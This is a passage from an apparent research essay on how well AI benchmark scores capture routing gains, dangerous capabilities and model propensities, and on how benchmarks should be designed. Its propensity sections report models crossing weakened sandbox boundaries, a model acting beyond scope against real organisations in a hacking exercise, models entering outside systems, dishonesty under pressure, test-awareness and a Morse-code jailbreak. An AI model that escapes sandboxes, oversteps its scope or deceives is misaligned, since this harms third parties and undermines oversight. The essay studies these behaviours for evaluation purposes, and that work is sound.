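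The paper's original title was *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, and its subtitle described a split between "reproducible specialist advantage" and "single-draw label noise". The revised version argues that no single percentage can describe this split because the split depends on the router. On MATH-500, the extra credit of 3.54 points would be 31% of the gap for a router that scored 80%, but 83% for one that scored 87%.

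The best single model, the natural comparison for the oracle test, scored 96.32% on GSM8K. U is 3.03 points higher, and 2.66 points of that gap (88%) are repeatable, while the other 12% is chance. These models are older and weaker than the current leaders, and nearly all of them would have little room to improve on such an easy test.

Even the repeatable part can come from something other than skill. Chen's models ran at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, so a model that did not know an answer might have made the same lucky guess all 30 times. BgGPT apparently answered "Yes" to every Web of Lies puzzle and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No", so between them they would solve all 250 on every rerun.

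### Five copies of one model

The estimate of R is also biased. With limited runs, the model with the highest observed success rate on a task has often just been lucky, so that rate tends to exceed the highest true rate. This effect, known as the winner's curse, makes the repeatable share in Chen's data look somewhat too large.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured the winner's curse in a case where there should be little real specialisation. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy attempted each of 240 new problems 16 times. A copy counted as covering a problem if its success rate was at least 10%, or two correct answers out of 16.

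The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best copy. To see how much of this gap could arise by chance, the researchers pooled the 80 answers to each problem and divided them at random into five groups of 16. The gap averaged 9.6 points for the random groups, so chance alone reproduced about 85% of the original gap.

A stricter version, based on the Rasch model, also kept each copy's total number of correct answers fixed. The p-values were 0.074 for the simple version and 0.063 for the stricter one, so neither test found significant specialisation.

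Cakiroglu and colleagues also used half of each copy's answers to choose the best copy for each problem and the other half to score it. The gap fell to 2.0 points. When they collected 64 new answers per copy instead of 16, the original calculation gave a gap of 5.8 points, but chance alone could produce 4.7 of those points.

These results do not rule out small differences between the copies. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, each test detected it only half the time with 16 answers per copy, and 90% of the time with 64. The tests did detect specialisation when the researchers trained the copies more intensively on different datasets. Copies of one model are also much more alike than models from competing companies, so the 85% shows that the method can mislead, but it is not an estimate for other groups.

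### More recent models

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 294 questions. The questions covered seven types of task, such as coding, mathematics and tool use, in English, Korean and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice at temperature 0, which should make the answers as consistent as possible, but 5.37% of the results changed between runs.

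In the first run, the best model solved 249 questions and the oracle solved 280. In the second, the best model solved 252 and the oracle solved 277. When Lee counted only questions that a model answered correctly both times, Opus 5 led with 245 and the oracle had 274, a gap of 29 questions, or 9.9 points.

Requiring two successes does not fully correct for chance, and on easy questions it can make the problem worse. If two copies of a model each have a 90% chance of success, one copy scores 90% on a single run and the pair scores 99%, a gap of 9 points. Under the two-run rule, one copy scores 81% and the pair 96%, a gap of 15 points. The best model loses credit for a question if it fails either run, while the oracle still gets credit if another model succeeded on both, which is usually the case on easy questions.

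Assigning the best model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29 questions, and assigning by language as well recovered two more. Seven of the eight questions missed when assigning by task type alone were coding questions. If this pattern holds, a buyer could learn most of what the single total leaves out from a short list of scores by task type.

However, Lee chose the best models using the same questions that measured the improvement. If all 14 models had an 80% chance on every question and their results were independent, picking the best model in each of seven groups would beat the best overall model by more than 15 questions by luck. Real models get many of the same questions right or wrong, so the effect is probably smaller, but only new questions could show how much of the 21-question improvement is real. The 294 questions are also 98 questions in three languages, so one unusual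 question can count three times.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured the gap between the best model and the oracle for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of four fairly easy tests, the best model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, a gap of 4.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the scores were 85.0% and 97.0%, a gap of 12 points. Both gaps include any correct answers due to luck. Four routers trained or prompted for the easier mixture closed almost none of the gap, and one, GPT-5-mini, sent every question to the best overall model.

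The results look much more nested on MATH-500, where models must write out an answer. Chen tested 67 models on 330 of its problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Some of these 17 may have faulty answer keys. According to the companion page, *CO · FAILURE*, the oracle beat the best model by only 1.2 points. The best model therefore failed about 21 problems, and the other 66 models together solved only about four of those.

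The format of the questions seems to matter. When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions without answer options, 12.7% of them were not solved by any model, so the oracle could score at most 87.3%. With answer options, the oracle scored 97.0% using the small models in LLMRouterBench. The two studies used different models, but correct guesses would produce a difference in this direction.

### How much complementarity remains

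For models released by August 2026, the measured gaps range from about 1 point on written mathematics to about 12 points on multiple-choice questions. The repeatable part is probably a few points on a broad mixture of tasks and larger for coding, where Lee found most of the exceptions within a task type. Neither Lee's two runs nor Josef Chen's figures are enough to estimate it precisely. The gaps of around 20 points in LLMRouterBench are too uncertain to use as estimates of lasting differences because they come from older models and many multiple-choice questions, and are not corrected for chance.

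A better estimate would need many independent runs of every model on every task. An evaluator could use half of the runs to pick the most successful model for each task, then score that model on the other half. With this method, two identical copies with a 50% chance of solving each task would have an average gap of zero. The score tends to be below the true average of R because the evaluator will sometimes pick the wrong model. Using the highest observed success rate on each task instead tends to give a figure above the true average. The two figures therefore give a likely range for the true value.

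The simulations by Cakiroglu and colleagues suggest that 16 runs are too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably, and that about 64 would be enough for a test like theirs. Lee's full set of questions cost about $50 per run, so 64 runs would cost about $3,200. It would be cheaper to rerun only the 29 questions that Opus 5 failed and another model solved. If an exception is real, Opus 5 should keep failing that question and the other model should keep solving it.

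The questions that matter most for this measurement may also be the least stable. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) studied the choice between ways of presenting web pages to AI agents. It found that the tasks where the choice mattered were the ones whose results flipped between identical reruns. The agents solved only 2% to 36% of the tasks, so the problem may be smaller for stronger agents.

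Identical reruns would miss some kinds of accidental success. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* reports that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change whether a model appears able to answer it. Evaluators could therefore vary the wording and shuffle the answer options between runs. With shuffled options, a model that always picks option A would no longer get the same questions right every time.

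## What a general score shows and misses about specific risks

People who assess AI risks want to know about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A general score is much easier to obtain than reliable results on these abilities. If dangerous abilities rise with the others, evaluators can use a general score to choose which models to test closely and to estimate when models might become dangerous.

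### How a general score can give early warning

Suppose a dangerous operation has five equally difficult steps, and an AI model must complete all of them. In the table, the Rasch model gives the chance of success at each step, and the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Model's ability minus the difficulty of each step | Chance on one step | Chance on all five |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.1% |
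| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% |

In the first row, the model completes the operation about once in 700 attempts, so a direct test would almost certainly record no successes. After its general ability rises by three units, the model succeeds more than half the time. Someone tracking general ability would have seen the model approaching that point while the direct test still recorded no successes.

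A general score gives a more reliable warning of a dangerous ability when the two are more closely correlated. If they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, about 1% of models with an average general score are at least one standard deviation above average in the dangerous ability. With a correlation of 0.7, about 8% are.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability across dozens of models. This is a flaw in a benchmark meant to measure safety, because a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. But a high correlation is useful when testing for a dangerous ability, because it makes the ability easier to predict from general capability.

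More recent results on computer security fit the idea of early warning. The Decoder reports a comparison by the security company XBOW of how many vulnerabilities each model found for every one it missed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found about 11, or about 92% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, or about 88%, and several earlier models found between 2 and 5, or about 67% to 83%.

Later Claude models show gains in several areas. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

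Biology results also improved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific work. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5.

These comparisons cover only a few models, mostly from one company, so they cannot establish how strong the correlation is. A better estimate would require running the same hazard tests on many companies' models. *FUSE* (2026) explains that such data are scarce because existing dangerous-capability tests tend to be specific to one developer, cover a single capability, or produce separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile.

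The vulnerability scores are totals, so they don't show whether the results are nested. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This is compatible with perfect nesting, because the only exceptions to nesting would be bugs that a weaker model found and Mythos missed.

Even an accurate general trend can give little warning that a model will succeed at a particular task. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in one protected part of the Chromium browser, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. Someone tracking a rising general score could have expected the next model to find more bugs, but not to start finding them in that part of the browser.

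A general score can also suggest a risk before the model poses it. In the biology exercise, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A model could therefore improve greatly on a biology quiz without overcoming the weaknesses that limit it in practice.

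### Systems missing from the rows

Some highly capable AI systems never appear on a general leaderboard. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, is a harmless example. AFP reported in November 2026 that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The model would fail every MMLU question and SWE-bench task because it doesn't answer questions or write code.

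If the hurricane model were added to a success matrix of language tasks, its row would contain only zeros, so the matrix would not reveal the model's ability. An empty set of solved tasks is a subset of every other set, so if the other rows formed a perfect Guttman scale, the matrix would remain one after the model was added.

The result changes if the evaluator also adds a column for hurricane forecasting. If the ladder of four models and four tasks gains this fifth task, which all four models fail, and a fifth model that solves only this task, Loevinger's H falls from 1 to 0.2. The hurricane model therefore breaks the nesting only when the matrix includes both the model and the forecasting task, and the usual matrix leaves the model out.

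AI systems that work with biological data raise the same problem with higher stakes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan for testing models trained on data such as DNA, proteins and chemical molecules. The company first compares the models' predictions with new research, then examines whether the models could help design harmful substances. For language models, it instead uses biology benchmarks and questions about biological weapons, which it also uses to compare the models with experts.

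Neither kind of test can replace the other. A model that predicts protein properties might score zero on written questions and still be useful to someone with harmful aims. A ranking based on those questions would place it below a language model that answers them well, even if the language model could not make the same predictions.

A language model that can operate a biological model as a tool may complete a task that neither model could complete alone. Separate rows for the two models would both show a failure on that task, so an evaluator would need a third row for the combination.

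### Ten hazardous tasks among a thousand

Even when a benchmark includes tasks that test a specific risk, its average score can obscure how models do on them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 10 of them hazardous, and three models get the following results.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved (of 990) | Hazardous tasks solved (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 590 | 10 | 60% |
| Q | 700 | 0 | 70% |
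| R | 600 | 0 | 60% |

P and R both score 60% on the 1,000 tasks, but P solves all 10 hazardous tasks and R solves none. If R learned to solve all 10 and nothing else changed, its score would rise to 61%. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a 60% score is about 1.5 points, so a reader who saw only the scores could not distinguish R's new ability from luck in the choice of tasks.

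A nestedness score would not help much either. Suppose Q solves all 590 of the ordinary tasks that P solves. Q then solves 98.3% of P's tasks, so the pattern looks almost perfectly nested, but the 10 tasks Q misses are the ones that matter for safety.

The problem would remain without those exceptions. If Q also solved the 10 hazardous tasks, its solved tasks would include all of P's, and the pair would be perfectly nested. Q would score 71%, but a reader could not tell from that score alone whether Q had solved the hazardous tasks. The reader would also need to know the tasks' order of difficulty or see a separate result for the hazardous tasks.

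Reporting results separately keeps ordinary tasks from obscuring the results on hazardous ones, but a test with 10 tasks is imprecise. A model with a 26% chance of solving each task would fail all 10 about 5% of the time. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do similar tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

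The relevant test may also be missing. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a system that gave dangerous instructions when people wrote their requests in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. Testing had not covered requests in that format. Because the failure was in what the system would refuse to do, a score for its knowledge, high or low, would not have revealed it.

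### Uneven results among OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its coding agents contribute to AI research and where their performance is uneven. Agents that do AI research well are a safety concern because they could speed up the development of more powerful models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but an estimated 25% of assignments to write code for running models and serving them to users.

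The 54-point difference is consistent with the nested pattern, because monitoring may be easier for every agent than writing the code. But an average can mislead a manager deciding which work to delegate. If half the assignments were of each kind, the agents' overall success rate would be 52%, far below their rate on monitoring and far above their rate on serving code.

Comparisons over time also depend on which tasks the agents are given. OpenAI estimated that success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they assigned, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better capability.

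An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring assignments and 25% on serving-code assignments. If monitoring makes up 20% of the work, the overall success rate is 35.8%. If researchers notice that the agents are good at monitoring and raise its share to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57.4%. That increase of about 22 points is almost as large as the one in OpenAI's data, even though the agents' abilities haven't changed.

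A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is somewhat less realistic, because real researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how useful the agents currently are in one company than of how many abilities they have.

### What models tend to do

A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. *The Singapore Consensus* says evaluators need to know both what dangerous capabilities a system has and how likely it is to use them. A high score for hacking does not show whether a model will attack without permission or whether it will refuse a request to attack.

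A task score can reward harmful behaviour. If a test gives a model a 1 for retrieving a protected file, the model gets the same credit whether it uses the permitted method or steals a password. Someone reading the success matrix would see that the model retrieved the file, but not whether it stole a password to do so.

Anthropic measured one such tendency with a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and observed whether models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports the following results:

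| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

Mythos 5.2 found substantially more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 but crossed the sandbox boundary about as often. It crossed the boundary about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, an earlier version of the same product. These crossing rates measure something other than capability, so they neither support nor contradict a nested pattern of abilities.

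A model could have a low rate in this test because it failed to find a password it could use. This is unlikely for Mythos 5.2, given its success in finding vulnerabilities. It is harder to rule out that the rate was low because the model recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

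Averaging over tendencies creates the same problem as averaging over abilities. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, it rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The 39% figure comes from a different test and does not contradict this rating, but a reader who saw only the rating would not have expected it.

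One kind of misbehaviour can also improve while another gets worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version between the two in the table, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to lie. Progress on one kind of misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence of progress on another.

Comparisons across companies suggest that a model's capability is only weakly related to its propensity for risky behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. The correlation was about 0.10, so general ability accounted for about 1% of the variation in safety. Models were more prone to risky behavior in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) than in biology or chemistry.

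A correlation this small is hard to estimate precisely. With 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.36 to 0.52. *PropensityBench* is good evidence against the idea that more capable models are automatically safe, but weaker evidence that capability and safety are unrelated.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. It also compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with how often they refused harmful requests, and the results suggested that the two may be independent. The studies used different models and different measures of safety, so their findings may not conflict. Neither study supports inferring how often a model refuses harmful requests from its general score.

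Safeguards outside a model can widen the gap between what it can do and what it does. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When these block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

A benchmark that included prohibited hacking tasks could therefore record failures for Fable and successes for weaker models tested without safeguards. This would break the nesting in the matrix because of the safeguards rather than a missing ability. Some cells in Fable's row would record the work of Opus 4.8. The row for Mythos would better show what someone could do with the underlying model after getting past the safeguards.

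The frequency of harmful behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%.

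Other incidents were much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had entered a real outside system, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in records the search had missed. At a rate of one in 47,000, a test with 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of finding no such cases.

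The two rates come from different models and tests. Many of the 141,000 runs may have offered no real opportunity to break in, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher than one in 47,000. To estimate the risk in actual use, an evaluator would need to know how often a model encounters such opportunities and what it does with them.

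## How to design and report evaluations

Benchmark scores serve several purposes, and a score that works well for one can fail at another. A buyer choosing between models needs a score that ranks them correctly. A company that wants a model to handle its paperwork needs to predict the model's success rate on tasks that no benchmark contains, so the size of the prediction error matters as well as the ranking. A developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards against misuse in biology has to judge that model on one kind of task, and an error there can do harm even if the score is right about every other model.

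Nestedness helps most with ranking models, because on almost every task in a well-nested matrix, the models that succeed have higher total scores than those that fail. It helps predict success on new tasks only if they resemble those in the matrix. It helps least with deciding whether a model is dangerous, because that depends on possible exceptions to the nested pattern.

### A procedure for maintainers

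The maintainer of a benchmark suite can check what its scores support in six steps:

1. **Keep the result of every run.** Record each model's answer to each task, along with the exact model version, prompt, tools, safeguards and release date. Choose pass marks before looking at the results. Anyone can calculate averages from these records later, but nobody can recover the records from the averages. If the budget is small, run everything twice and save the rest for step 5.
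2. **Measure nestedness.** Calculate the row score of NODF, preferably in its stable variant. If the score is high, go on to step 3 before drawing any conclusion. If it is low, compare two runs of the same model. If they overlap hardly more than runs of different models do, the suite needs more runs or more reliable scoring, not more dimensions.
3. **Compare the matrix with others that have the same margins.** Use one run at a time, because majority votes over several runs do not follow the Rasch model even if the single runs do. If the real matrix is typical, the totals are adequate for ranking. If it is less nested, look for specialisms and linked questions. If it is more nested, try weighting tasks by their discrimination. If few other matrices have the same margins, report that the test was uninformative.
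4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 within one release window.** Use models released within about three months of one another. If a clear order remains, buyers can use the total. If it disappears, keep the total for tracking progress over the years and give buyers separate scores for each domain. One window may contain only a few models, so combine several before deciding.
5. **Inspect the exceptions.** List the tasks that a weaker model solved and a stronger one failed, starting with the largest differences in success rate. Run both models again on these tasks, with reworded questions and shuffled answer options.
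6. **Test whether several dimensions predict better than one.** Hide some of the tasks, and predict the results on them from a single index and from several factors. Compare the errors on models that played no part in fitting either method. If the factors do better, look for domain scores worth publishing. If they do not, publish the index and report only hazardous domains separately.

The right response to an exception in step 5 depends on its cause:

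| What the maintainer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The exception disappears on new runs | Treat it as chance |
| The answer key is wrong | Correct it and rescore every model |
| The stronger model refused, or a safeguard blocked it | Record a refusal, and test hazardous tasks again without safeguards |
| The weaker model probably saw the solution in training | Replace the task |
| The weaker model also succeeds on new tasks of the same kind | Write more such tasks and report a separate score |

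Hazardous tasks need step 5 even if the matrix looks well nested.

### Adding and removing benchmarks

Sha and Zhao offer a four-step workflow that needs only a table of scores:

1. **Flag redundant pairs.** If two benchmarks have a rank correlation above 0.9, one of them may be unnecessary.
2. **Calculate the suite's effective dimensionality.** If it is below 2, treat the suite as nearly one-dimensional and look for benchmarks that differ from the existing ones.
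3. **Recalculate it every quarter.** A lasting fall may mean that the models have become more alike.
4. **Check new benchmarks before adding them.** The highest correlation with any existing benchmark should be below 0.7.

They also recommend comparing the components with those of shuffled data, and checking whether effective dimensionality still rises as more models are added, before making a major decision such as retiring a benchmark.

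The second and fourth steps can conflict. If every pair in a suite of K benchmarks has a correlation of r, the suite's effective dimensionality is K / (1 + (K − 1)r²). Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.69 would each pass the check for new benchmarks, but the suite would count as nearly one-dimensional, with an effective dimensionality of about 1.8. At that correlation, one benchmark explains less than half of the variance in another. The cut-offs are therefore more useful for flagging suites that need a closer look than as strict rules.

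Removing a redundant benchmark can change a ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved more than 100 places. One likely reason is that the original average counted the ability measured by both benchmarks twice.

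Zhu proposes that builders who want to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct run the same structural and predictive tests that were applied to the economic benchmarks. The benchmark passes the structural test if, after adjustment for date, it separates from the general factor in an analysis that lets factors correlate. It passes the predictive test if several factors predict its scores better than the average of the other benchmarks does, and the 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero.

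| Structural test | Predictive test | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The benchmark adds a new construct |
| Fail | Pass | It shares structure with the others beyond the general index, but forms no factor of its own |
| Fail | Fail | It measures the general trend of progress again |

The last verdict can be wrong about a benchmark that measures a truly new skill. Such a benchmark would probably fail both tests, because a factor requires several benchmarks that share something, and no combination of existing scores can predict a truly new skill. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark with no similar benchmarks needs outside evidence, such as results on real work. A builder can also split the new tasks into two halves. If the halves rank models similarly but the older benchmarks predict both halves poorly, the new benchmark is not redundant.

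### When a domain score adds information

Educational testers call the score on one part of a test a subscore. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. Under these guidelines, a subscore adds information if it estimates a test-taker's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the test-taker would get over many equivalent versions of that part.

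The comparison uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or the share of the error that disappears compared with guessing the group's average for everyone. For the subscore, this equals its reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. For the total, it equals

(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total.

Suppose a suite's total score has a reliability of 0.95, and models' true cybersecurity scores have a correlation of 0.9 with their true totals. Using the total to estimate a model's true cybersecurity score removes 0.81 × 0.95, or 77%, of the error. A 40-task cybersecurity section with a reliability of 0.85 removes 85%, so its score is worth reporting. If the maintainer cuts the section to 10 similar tasks, its reliability falls to 0.59 under the standard formula for shortened tests, and the total becomes the better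 measure of cybersecurity ability.

Many real subscores fail this test. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) analyses an exam for future teachers with four sections of 30 questions. For mathematics, the subscore removed 85% of the error and the total score removed 76%. For the other three sections, the total score did better. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no subscore that added information. Simulations suggested that, to add information, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for unreliability.

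Short sections can produce convincing but false profiles. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent forms with 10 questions per subject. On one form, 373 people scored low in mathematics and high in science. On each of the other two forms, only about half of these people did better in science than in mathematics.

Estimating a true subscore from both the observed subscore and the total removed more error than using either alone, in all four sections. For example, one candidate had an almost average total but got only 12 of 30 mathematics questions right. The estimate of the true mathematics score was 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both. Combining the scores would also suit a company predicting a model's results on the company's own tasks. But it pulls the estimates for unusual models towards the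 average, so it could hide a real talent for hacking in a model that is weak overall.

Designers can estimate a subscore's value from pilot data. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, give the formula

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test,

where the correlation is corrected for unreliability and a value above 1 means that the subscore adds information. If the correlation is 0.9, the reliability must be at least 0.89. The formula comes from simulated licensing exams, so AI evaluators should check it against their own data.

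For AI models, the answer also depends on which models are tested. Testing very old and very new models together makes every score look reliable, so a maintainer advising buyers should use models released around the same time. Such a group may be small, so a subscore's apparent advantage could be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether the advantage is statistically significant.

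Haberman's criterion averages the error over all test-takers, so a subscore can fail it even when that subscore would have revealed one dangerous exception. If a hazard section fails the criterion, the maintainer should add tasks to the section and keep publishing its results.

### Shorter tests and what they miss

When a benchmark's tasks are redundant, evaluators can run far fewer of them. Sha and Zhao found that 8% of the tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard were enough to put about 97.5% of model pairs in the same order as the full set. BigCodeBench needed 56% of its tasks to do the same.

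Short tests can also predict results on new tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model with one general ability and three others, then used it to choose questions for AI models left out of the fitting. After each answer, the statistical model updated the AI model's estimated abilities and selected the question that would most improve the predictions. With 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

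Some questions use far more resources than others. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables used 60 times as many as one about world religions. When the researchers also considered resource use in choosing questions, the number of tokens needed to reach the 7-point error fell by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the questions that used the fewest resources did not work. The main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

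These savings do not carry over to danger thresholds, because an average error of 7 points over 112 tasks could include ten errors of 60 points if the other errors averaged less than 2. Choosing the most informative questions adds to the problem. In a statistical model with one ability, a question's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. A question with a 1% chance gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance, so a weak AI model would rarely be given the hard hazardous tasks on which a success would be most surprising.

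Even a very high correlation between a general index and a hazard score leaves room for error. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95. If the hazard score predicted from the index is half a standard deviation below the danger threshold, the model still has about a 5% chance of being above it. A few such errors hardly matter in a ranking of a hundred models, but a single one could be serious in a decision to release a model without safeguards. A moderately low general score is therefore a poor reason to skip hazard tests, though a high score is a good reason to run more of them.

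Hazard tests also need enough tasks to support a negative result. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 60 failures in a row on tasks sampled at random from the domain.

### What saturated benchmarks no longer show

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their differences are too small to separate from chance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks with the index

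S = e^(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the top models are almost indistinguishable. They classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends on the formula for the standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top scores on 400 questions are 92% and 88%, the index is 0.84, which counts as high. With the full 400 in the formula, it is 0.03, which counts as low. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, but the benchmarks' order on the index was similar (rank correlation 0.92). The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated. The index also ignores how high the scores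 are, so it can be high for a difficult benchmark on which all the top models score 30%.

Saturated tasks also inflate nestedness scores, so maintainers should repeat the calculation using only the tasks that some current models fail. If a weaker model solves 40 of 100 hard tasks and a stronger one solves 60, with 24 in common, the stronger model solves 60% of the tasks that the weaker one solves. Adding 900 tasks that both models solve raises the figure to 98%.

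Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not always bad. A saturated hazard test still shows that models have reached the level it covers, but measuring how far they exceed that level requires a harder test.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only eight were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula gives them smaller standard errors. The researchers recommend refreshing the questions, publishing uncertainty intervals and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

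### Ranks without equal units

A nested matrix puts models in order but does not measure the distances between them. In the four-model ladder, A solves four tasks and B solves three. If the maintainer adds ten tasks that only A can solve, A's total becomes 14 and B's stays at 3. The models are the same and the matrix is still perfectly nested, but A's lead grows from 1 task to 11.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures of AI capability all have a version of this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, an analyst needs a scale on which one unit always represents the same improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units by assuming that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves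 can fit the scores about as well but would give different distances between models. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

The choice of curve may not change the overall result much. The essay describes the choice of benchmarks as a bigger problem, because designers pick tasks on which current models score differently. A steady rise in the index could therefore partly reflect how quickly designers make their benchmarks harder.

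An evaluator can safely report that model A ranks above model B or solves 20 more of the tasks tested, but not that A is twice as capable. A claim that progress is accelerating should at least hold under several plausible curves. A danger threshold is clearer when stated as a concrete result, such as completing a specified operation in half of all attempts, than as a value on a general index.

### Thresholds in European law and company policies

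The EU's AI Act places additional duties, including extra testing, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It identifies these models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, which is a rough stand-in for general capability. According to GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, models enter this class if their training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Office can add others after assessing their capabilities.

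The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way for providers of models in this class to meet their additional duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers following the code must always assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. An unremarkable general score does not exempt a model from any of these assessments.

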